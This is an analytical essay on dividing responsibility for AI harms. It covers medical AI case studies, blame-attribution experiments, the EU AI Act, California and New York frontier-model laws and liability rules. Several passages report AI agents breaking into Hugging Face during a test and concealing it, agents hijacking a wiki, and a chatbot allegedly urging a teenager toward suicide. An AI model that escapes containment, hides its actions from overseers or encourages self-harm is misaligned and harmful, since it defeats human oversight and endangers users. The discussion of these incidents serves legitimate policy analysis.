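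The university was careless, because any competent medical statistician could have told it that results from a specialist clinic don't carry over to a general hospital. Nothing was wrong with the developer's original model, but several parties could have protected the patient.

| Preventive task | Who can do it | Who should | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the original model and publish its known weaknesses | Developer, and outside testers with access | Developer | Independent evaluators |
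| Choose training records that resemble future patients | University | University | A statistician outside the project |
| Test the retrained model on ordinary patients | University or hospital | University | Medical regulator |
| State which patients the tool is for | University | University | Hospital |
| Try the tool on local patients before relying on it | Hospital | Hospital | Medical regulator |
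| Confirm the diagnosis before risky treatment | Doctor | Doctor | Hospital |
| Look for wrong diagnoses and report them | Doctor, hospital and, sometimes, patient | Hospital | Medical regulator |
| Stop the tool when it proves dangerous | Hospital, university, developer or regulator | Hospital first, then university | Medical regulator |
| Set the standard of evidence for medical tools | State | State | Legislature and courts |

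The university has the most to do because it made the change and chose the evidence for it. The developer doesn't have to check every customer's medical results, but it should cut off access to the retrained model if the university ignores reports of harm. The hospital should stop using the tool before either of them acts, because its own patients are in danger and it doesn't need anyone's permission.

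Leaving everything to the doctor would be a mistake. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study about a tool for heart patients, most respondents thought healthcare professionals should be fully responsible for using AI in medical decisions. Some cardiologists hesitated because they couldn't see how the software worked and worried about its errors. Their concern was reasonable, because the patient's doctor could have ordered a confirming test but could not have learned from one patient that the model was wrong about 98% of those it flagged.

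In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, developers and health professionals mostly favoured shared responsibility because no single person or organisation could take all of it. Patients thought the health system or their own clinician should determine whether an algorithm was safe, but most were more concerned with who would help them if a prediction was wrong. Sharing responsibility is reasonable, but without a list of tasks it leads back to the problem of many hands.

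### The same case with downloaded weights

Suppose the university had downloaded the weights and retrained the model on its own computers. The developer couldn't observe the training or cut off access afterwards, so it should publish its warnings with the weights. It should also correct them if it learns more, though it can't be sure the university will read the correction.

The university can now examine the model's internal activity and keep using the exact version it tested, whereas a developer might update or withdraw a model it offers through an interface. Under the rule proposed by Barrett and colleagues, this added capability gives the university more tasks. It must guard the patient records that the system processes, install corrections and monitor use, because nobody else will.

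If the university then publishes its retrained weights, it can't recall them, just as the developer of an open-weight model can't. It should therefore test the tool on ordinary patients before publishing, and state prominently that it has tested the tool only on certain kinds of patient. A hospital that retrains the tool further also becomes a modifier and should run its own tests.

### Duties that nobody can hand on

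If the university hired a firm to test its model, it would still have to supervise that firm, as in Goodin's account of task-responsibility.

An organisation can't pass on the duty to disclose what it alone knows. If a developer has discovered that its model sounds as confident about wrong diagnoses as about right ones, no customer can give that warning for it. A contract term forbidding medical use wouldn't replace the warning, particularly if the developer knew that hospitals were using the model anyway.

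No one can delegate the duty to stop doing harm, either. Once the hospital knows the tool is misdiagnosing its patients, it can't keep using the tool while the university investigates, even if the university was supposed to find the fault.

Under English law, some duties of care can't be delegated. In *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority owed such a duty to a pupil whose school swimming lesson was run by contractors. Hospitals can owe similar duties to patients. A court might not extend the rule to software that a hospital buys, but a patient is in much the same position as the pupil, because the patient is in the hospital's care and has no say in who supplies its tools.

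Users have fewer duties, but they are still responsible for their own choices. A doctor who uses a tool on a child, knowing that it is only for adults, can't blame its maker for the result.

The state has powers that companies' promises can't replace. It can compel a company to disclose a danger, send in inspectors, and require all competitors to run the same test so that none gains by skipping it. It should also make sure that every important task is assigned to someone, because only the state has the authority to do so.

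But governments have their own aims when dividing up duties. Hedlund studied the documents of the EU process that led to the Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law and found that competition was its primary value. The process gave designers and other technical experts the job of building ethics into AI without settling which values to include. The possibility of artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, gradually dropped out of the discussion. A company that notices a danger missing from the law therefore shouldn't conclude that nobody is responsible for it.

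### How people actually divide responsibility

Hedlund and Persson (2025), in *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, interviewed experts who influence AI development about how they would distribute forward-looking responsibility for making it safe and democratic. The experts worked at research institutions, private companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations. Their answers differed, but influence stood out as an important reason for giving someone responsibility, which is notable because the experts were themselves chosen for their influence. Several experts thought about responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would require. Interviews like these can show how experts reason but not how common each view is.

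Members of the public also assign developers a large share of the responsibility, at least when they look back at a harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with British and American participants. Everyone read a fictional story about the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 the extent to which each party caused the loss, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome.

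In the first experiment, a user asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose to hack the accounts. The 50 participants rated how much each had caused the loss, giving the AI an average of 80 and the user 42. In the second, with about 160 participants, those who read that the user had explicitly told the AI to break into the bank gave the user 82 and the AI 62. When the AI chose the crime itself, participants again rated it above the user. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. In the third experiment, an AI instructed a man who did the hacking. Participants rated the man as the greater cause whether or not the AI had suggested the crime.

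The fourth experiment added a developer and had 159 participants in its final sample. In the misuse story, the user ordered the break-in. The developer had discovered before release that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the misalignment story, the user asked only for money and went grocery shopping, and the developer had failed to run adequate security tests. The average ratings were:

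| Story and question | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: cause | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Misuse: blame | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Misuse: foreseeability | 71 | 53 | 81 |
| Misalignment: cause | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Misalignment: blame | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Misalignment: foreseeability | 25 | 61 | 62 |

Participants blamed a criminal user only slightly more than a reckless developer. So they didn't treat the user's free choice as cancelling the developer's contribution, as a strict reading of Hart and Honoré might. In the misalignment story, they blamed the developer most and the user fairly little for leaving the AI alone. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* reports a similar ordering in a separate experiment, where average responsibility ratings were 70 for an AI company, 49 for the AI and 43 for the patients involved.

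Carro and Lagnado also found a pattern resembling the problem of many hands. In the misalignment story, the user's average blame was 50 when the story didn't mention a developer and 36 when it did. In the fifth experiment, which had a final sample of 160 participants, the user's causal rating was 51 when the story described the AI as a single system and 25 when it described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. The user had done the same thing in both versions, and participants rated each party on a separate scale, so raising one party's rating didn't require lowering another's.

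If real users and managers judge themselves the same way, they may feel less responsible each time another supplier joins the chain, which is a reason to assign their tasks in writing beforehand. The experiments didn't test this, and none of the stories included a modifier or a deployer. In both stories that included a developer, the developer was at fault, so we can't infer from the ratings how much people would blame a developer that had tested its model properly.

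## Laws that set duties before any harm

Companies that share a model can agree in writing who will run each test, but nothing obliges them to. A statute can impose duties on all of them. The European Union, California and New York have each enacted a statute for developers of the most capable models, and each assigns what Hart called role-responsibility. To understand each law, we need to know who holds the duty, what triggers it, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what happens if the developer breaches it.

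The laws differ most in what they require of developers. A law can require a developer to meet a safety standard, with someone else judging whether it has, or to publish a safety plan and follow it. Under the second kind of law, a developer can comply by following a weak plan.

### Duties of every provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act (2024) binds any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for models placed on the market before that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

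Article 53 requires all of these providers to document how they trained and tested their models and to give this documentation to the authorities on request. They must give companies that build on the models enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows no change to these duties.

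The duty to inform other companies does the most to prevent harm. If a developer knew that its model sometimes left English words in Spanish text, the company that built the pharmacy's labelling program would be entitled to hear about it. But Article 53 wouldn't require the developer to look for the fault or fix it.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption is understandable because anyone can examine such a model. However, a hospital that downloads one may not be able to work out its weaknesses from the weights, and the developer can't correct the hospital's copy later, so the hospital needs a warning more than it would with a closed model.

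### Models with systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health or security, for example. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

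WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that its model is presumed to pose systemic risk, but may argue that it poses none. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk after considering its abilities, data and reach. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can start that process, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

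*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, sets extra duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

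A provider that documents a grave risk but does nothing about it violates Article 55. The duty to mitigate resembles one of Goodin's task-responsibilities, since it leaves the choice of methods to the provider. It doesn't guarantee safety, though, and the article doesn't define "adequate" or specify how much risk may remain.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives details on some of these duties. Independent experts drafted it, including Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who wrote its safety and security chapter. Providers may choose to sign the Code and rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't sign must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

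CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. So the Code covers both misuse and misalignment. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and reassess it, and may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only once the risk is acceptable.

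The Code's main weakness is that each signatory sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, although it must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code also requires each signatory to say who within the company is responsible for each risk, who monitors it and who provides independent assurance. This is close to what Thompson recommended for governments, and it might have helped at OpenAI, where one team knew about the agents' message board but the leaders handling the crash did not.

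Signatories' deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But an agent may escape without doing measurable damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a case in which agents took over a wiki but stole nothing, and notes that no deadline clearly applied. OpenAI filed a report anyway, but if reporting rules depend on harm, regulators will lose the warnings that near misses provide.

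### When a modifier becomes a provider

Anyone who modifies another provider's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is substantial. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a change as substantial if it uses more than one-third of the original model's training computation. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the Commission's guidelines set a fixed threshold instead, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

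If a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, someone modifying it would become a provider only by using more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Typical fine-tuning takes less than 1% of the original training compute, which here is under 6 × 10²³ operations, so it would have to be more than thirty times larger to count. The university that retrained a model to diagnose an autoimmune disease would be far below this threshold, but its model could still come under medical-device law and the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems.

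Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model may also use very little computation, yet make the model much more dangerous. The guidelines could cover this if the law firm CMS reads them correctly. According to its *General-purpose AI models*, the one-third figure is only indicative, and the test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This test is better because it concerns the danger directly. But the Commission decides whom to pursue, and its FAQ calls such cases exceptional and describes them by computation alone. For now, modifiers who remove safeguards face little legal risk under this part of the Act.

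### Enforcement and the Commission's inquiry

For the first year, the Commission couldn't penalise anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A further regulation, in force since 10 August, covers how providers must give access to their models and how the Commission must conduct proceedings, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

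The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the provider's side before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, so it could fine a company like Birch, which skipped its test and happened to cause no harm. The money doesn't go to victims, who must seek compensation under other laws, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

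Enforcement also requires staff. Before the new powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They can call on outside experts, but they have to judge the work of companies with far more staff and money.

The Commission began by sending some providers formal requests for information. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had confirmed the first requests by early September, and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes that not every provider received one. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered this insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes Virkkunen as saying the requests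 concern "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". One question is whether companies run models in environments the models can't escape.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had made no finding against either company.

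### Whether the research exemption covers testing

The investigations would face a legal difficulty because the agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

Three provisions appear to put such a test outside the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The other two are exemptions, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*. Article 2(6) covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) covers any research, testing or development activity before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms that the second exemption includes testing intended to lead to a product.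 For these reasons, Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Lawyers who commented on the inquiry in October thought so too.

Others disagree. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report this incident, though companies may not have to report future ones. OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office, but a cautious company might do that without believing it had to.

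There are four main arguments for applying the Act:

1. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks that stem from "the development" of models with systemic risk, as well as from their sale and use. The obvious reply is that an unreleased model doesn't count as a general-purpose model at all, so "development" must mean the earlier development of a model now on the market.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. If it was on the EU market by July, the exemption for testing before market placement no longer covered it. This argument is strong but narrow, since it wouldn't apply if the research model had acted alone.
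3. Using a model internally may amount to putting it into service. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. However, the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use in the Union, and a test on American computers may not qualify.
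4. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing "in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were certainly real. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data. An escape from a laboratory test fits that poorly.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examined these provisions before the attack and suggested that they can complement one another. One sensible way to reconcile them is to distinguish testing a model from using it for other work. Training a new model and measuring its abilities would be exempt, but using the finished model for months to write the company's software would not. The end of Recital 25 supports this reading, since it keeps the Act in force for other AI systems used to conduct research.

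On this reading, the Commission has a good case over any released model that took part, but a poor one over the research model. This result is unsatisfactory because lawmakers exempted research to protect scientific freedom, which doesn't plausibly include breaking into another company's servers. Article 2(8) requires exempt activities to comply with other EU law, so rules on data protection and computer crime can still apply. But those rules mostly concern what happened, whereas Article 55 would have required OpenAI to assess the danger beforehand.

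### California's duty to have a plan

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

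A large developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

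The plan must explain how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will evade the company's oversight. The developer sends summaries of its assessments of these internal-use risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. California's law therefore expressly covers internal use, which the EU's lawyers are arguing about.

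The law doesn't specify how good the plan must be. Suppose Alder and Birch were large frontier developers and the tests they cancelled were for autonomous hacking. If they promised in their plans to test for a week before every release, both broke the law on launch day, even though Birch's agent injured nobody. If they promised to test "where practicable", both might have complied. A developer can also weaken its plan, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

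Still, there is a good argument for this approach, because legislators know less than developers about which tests work, and a test written into law could be obsolete within a year. A published plan lets customers, journalists and competitors see when a company has promised little. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that publishes an impressive plan and ignores it takes a legal risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. For a company with billions in revenue, that is less of a deterrent than the EU's percentage-based fines.

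All frontier developers must publish basic information when they release a new frontier model, and must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The attack on Hugging Face probably wasn't such an incident, because it killed and injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. But the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The state could argue that the attack qualifies on this ground, because OpenAI's agents hid what they had done and ExploitGym measured hacking rather than deception. The state would first have to show that the model's training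 had passed 10²⁶ operations.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act may go further because it names development as a trigger, according to Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The commentary adds that the main disclosure duties in both states still begin at deployment.

### New York and the federal government

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have violated this rule even while fully following its own safety plan.

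Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which enacted them in 2026. The amended Act drops the prohibition and largely follows California's law, with the same computation and revenue thresholds and a similar duty to publish and follow a plan. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York is stricter than California in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will provide continuing oversight of large developers.

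The loss of the original prohibition matters more than these differences, because under the amended Act nobody in New York can forbid a release for being too dangerous. Developers complained that "unreasonable risk" was vague. The complaint was reasonable, since there is little established practice to compare their conduct with, but negligence law has used an equally vague standard for generations.

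A federal law could override both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and as of autumn 2026 Congress had debated an override but not passed one. Developers therefore can't treat the state duties as suspended, though they may hesitate to spend much on meeting duties that might be overridden.

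### What a compute threshold catches

Legislators use computation as a trigger because a developer can measure it before anyone has tested the model. A common approximation for a language model's training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text, called tokens, in its training. A model with 400 billion such weights and 30 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, whereas in California and New York it wouldn't be a frontier model.

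Computation is only a rough guide to capability, though. If that model's developer had better data and methods than a rival that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, its model might be more capable than the rival's, but only the rival's would be a frontier model.

The developer of the more capable model might still come under the laws, because training even one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. A frontier developer needs a plan if its revenue is high enough. The plan, and the reports the developer must publish when it releases a model, have to cover only its frontier models. A company that has never trained a model above the threshold has none of these duties, however capable its models are.

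California adds the operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to those used in the original training. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the model is covered.

Without these figures, outsiders can only estimate whether a model is covered, so a regulator needs the developer's records to be sure. The EU obtains these records by imposing notification and documentation duties on developers.

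The states' threshold will probably become less useful over time, because better methods let developers achieve the same results with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that first took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶ a year later and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after that. A fixed threshold would cover the first company to reach a dangerous ability but not the companies that reached it later with less computation.

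Lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ would help for a while, but it would eventually cover many harmless models too. It is better to use computation as a first filter and let a regulator add models based on their capabilities, as the EU does. Developers would then be less certain which models are covered, and the regulator would need staff able to judge those capabilities. California has a modest procedure for keeping its definitions current. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change them.

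### Which duties the laws cover

The table compares the laws with the duties developers owe for misuse and misalignment. The EU column covers models with systemic risk, and the state columns cover large frontier developers. None of the three laws expressly requires a developer whose agents break into a system to tell the system's owner, although the owner needs to know soonest.

| Duty | EU AI Act | California | New York, from January 2027 |
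|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Required | As the developer's plan provides | As the developer's plan provides |
| Refuse dangerous help | Must mitigate the risk, by means it chooses | Only if the plan provides for it | Only if the plan provides for it |
| Monitor use and check identity | Only as a possible means of mitigation | Only if the plan provides for it | Only if the plan provides for it |
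| Delay or stage a release | Code signatories may not proceed while a risk is unacceptable | Must review risks before release, by its own criteria | Similar to California; the amended Act dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases |
| Protect the weights | Adequate cybersecurity required | Plan must cover unreleased weights | Similar to California |
| Contain and monitor models in internal use | Disputed for unreleased models | Plan must cover it, with regular summaries to the state | Plan must cover it |
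| Stop a dangerous internal test | Disputed for unreleased models | Only if the plan provides for it | Only if the plan provides for it |
| Report incidents to the state | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical incidents, within 15 days | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| Warn the victims and repair the harm | No express duty to warn or compensate them | No express duty | No express duty |

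## Liability after harm in statutes and court cases

Fines under the EU, California and New York statutes don't go to the people a model has injured, so an injured person needs a liability rule to get compensation. Liability rules differ in what must have happened, what the injured person must prove, and whether the defendant must have broken an earlier duty.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

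The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A model released in November 2026 will generally fall under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, even if it injures somebody in 2028.

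According to DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice of the Directive's publication, the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Suppose the pharmacy chain with the Spanish labels operates in Ireland, and a customer falls ill after taking eleven tablets because her label said *once*, which is Spanish for eleven. She has to prove that the labelling program was defective, that she suffered damage of a kind the Directive covers, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless.

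A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, who it is meant for, and whether it can keep learning after release.

The customer can't see how the software company tested its program, but if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose them, the court presumes that the program was defective. It also presumes a defect if the program obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that kind of defect,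 as an overdose is when a label shows the wrong dose.

The most important presumption for AI applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the customer to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure. She then only has to show that the defect or causal link is likely, and the court presumes it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The Directive doesn't require the breach of an earlier duty, but such a breach can make a claim much easier to win. It isn't settled whether the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks counts as a mandatory safety rule under the Directive. If it does, a developer that ignored a risk it had documented would start the lawsuit with a presumption against it.

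### Defects that nobody could have found

Under the Directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect was undiscoverable given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, regardless of what the company itself knew. Cedar, which tested its agent competently and missed a fault, deserves no blame if its search was reasonable, but to escape liability it would also have to show that the best available methods couldn't have found the fault. Alder, which cancelled its test, would have no defence if its agent had deleted a family's photographs and a week of testing would have revealed the flaw.

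For products that the manufacturer still controls, the relevant knowledge includes what becomes discoverable after release. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose later if the cause was its own update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. These rules fit closed models well, because their developers run them and can correct them for all users at once. The Directive defines control to include the ability to supply updates, but how that applies is less clear when a developer can publish corrected weights and can't make anyone install them.

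The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a model as a hobby should therefore not be liable under it, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers for its paid services may be, because supply can be commercial under the Directive even when it is free of charge.

### Parts, modifiers and criminals

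The customer with the wrong label could sue the software company. She could also sue the model's developer if the company built the model into the program and the model made the program defective. No contract term can take away either claim, but the developer would have a defence if the fault lay in the program's design rather than the model. If both are liable, she can recover her full damages from either and leave them to divide the cost.

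Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules set their own threshold, a change is substantial if it creates or increases a hazard and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee. This test depends on hazard rather than computing power, so it could cover someone who strips a model's safeguards using far less compute than the AI Act's one-third figure.

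Changes the original manufacturer authorises count as within its control. A developer that sells fine-tuning through its own interface therefore appears to remain exposed to liability when a customer's fine-tuning makes the model dangerous. That seems fair, because the developer sells the service and can monitor it.

The Directive also covers some misuse. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because a third party's act contributed to the damage. If a chatbot were defective because it would help plan an attack, the attacker's guilt wouldn't reduce the compensation its manufacturer owed the victim. The victim would still have to prove the defect and that it contributed to the damage. Any injured person can claim, even if they never used the product.

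However, many of the harms discussed so far fall outside the Directive. It compensates only human beings, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. This list doesn't cover the £40,000 that the jeweller sent to a thief. Hugging Face can't claim compensation because it is a company. A manufacturer also isn't liable for a product that it never placed on the market or put into service.

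### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered some of these losses by helping people bring fault-based claims under national law. In some countries, such claims are open to companies and cover purely financial loss.

Under this proposal, a claimant would have had to show that the defendant breached a duty of care meant to prevent the damage, that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, and that the output had caused the damage. The court would then have presumed the link between the breach and the output, which is often the hardest part to prove. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal always required a breach of duty, and the AI Act would have supplied many of those duties.

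In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it formally did so later that year. The jeweller can still sue for negligence, but negligence law differs across the 27 member states, and they share no presumption about what happened inside the model.

### American statutes and proposals

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to operators that offer Californians a chatbot able to sustain a humanlike relationship over many conversations. An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

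A person injured by a violation of the statute can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If an operator failed to send a child 30 reminders, the child was injured as a result, and the court counted each omission separately, the minimum would be $30,000. The claimant doesn't have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have sent the reminders, because the statute already requires them. But the statute imposes few duties, and none covers a user who threatens somebody else. A developer that only supplies the model for another company's chatbot also isn't the operator.

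The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go much further by classifying AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue a developer for unreasonable design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system, and neither could use contract terms to waive liability. Such a law would settle whether software is a product, which American courts disagree on.

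Other bills would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, concerns AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work. A developer that published specified information about a tool's design, limits and known failures would be immune from civil claims over the tool's errors, except in cases of misconduct such as recklessness. This would reward disclosure, which helps doctors allow for a tool's weaknesses. But if the maker of the tool that misdiagnosed the tuberculosis patient had disclosed its error rate and done nothing to reduce it, the patient might have had a claim only against the people who relied on the tool.

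The table compares these rules with ordinary negligence.

| Rule | What must have happened | What the claimant must prove | Earlier duty it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | An injury the law recognises | Duty, breach, causation and harm | Reasonable care |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Death, injury, or damage to private property or data | Defect, damage and causal link, with the help of presumptions | None, though breaking a safety rule can create a presumption |
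| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Damage covered by national law | Fault, and the system's part in the damage | A duty of care in EU or national law |
| California's SB 243 | An injury resulting from a violation | The violation and the injury | The operator's listed duties |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Harm from an AI system | Depends on the claim: poor design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect | Reasonable care, a promise, or none |

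### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most detailed American ruling on liability for a chatbot's effect on a user is the *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The defendants had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so the facts below had not been tested in evidence.

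Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and it was listed as suitable for children of 12 and over. Sewell mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations became romantic and sexual. He withdrew from his family and left the basketball team. A therapist, who didn't know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told a character that he could come home to her right away. The character urged him to, and moments later he took his own life.

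His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

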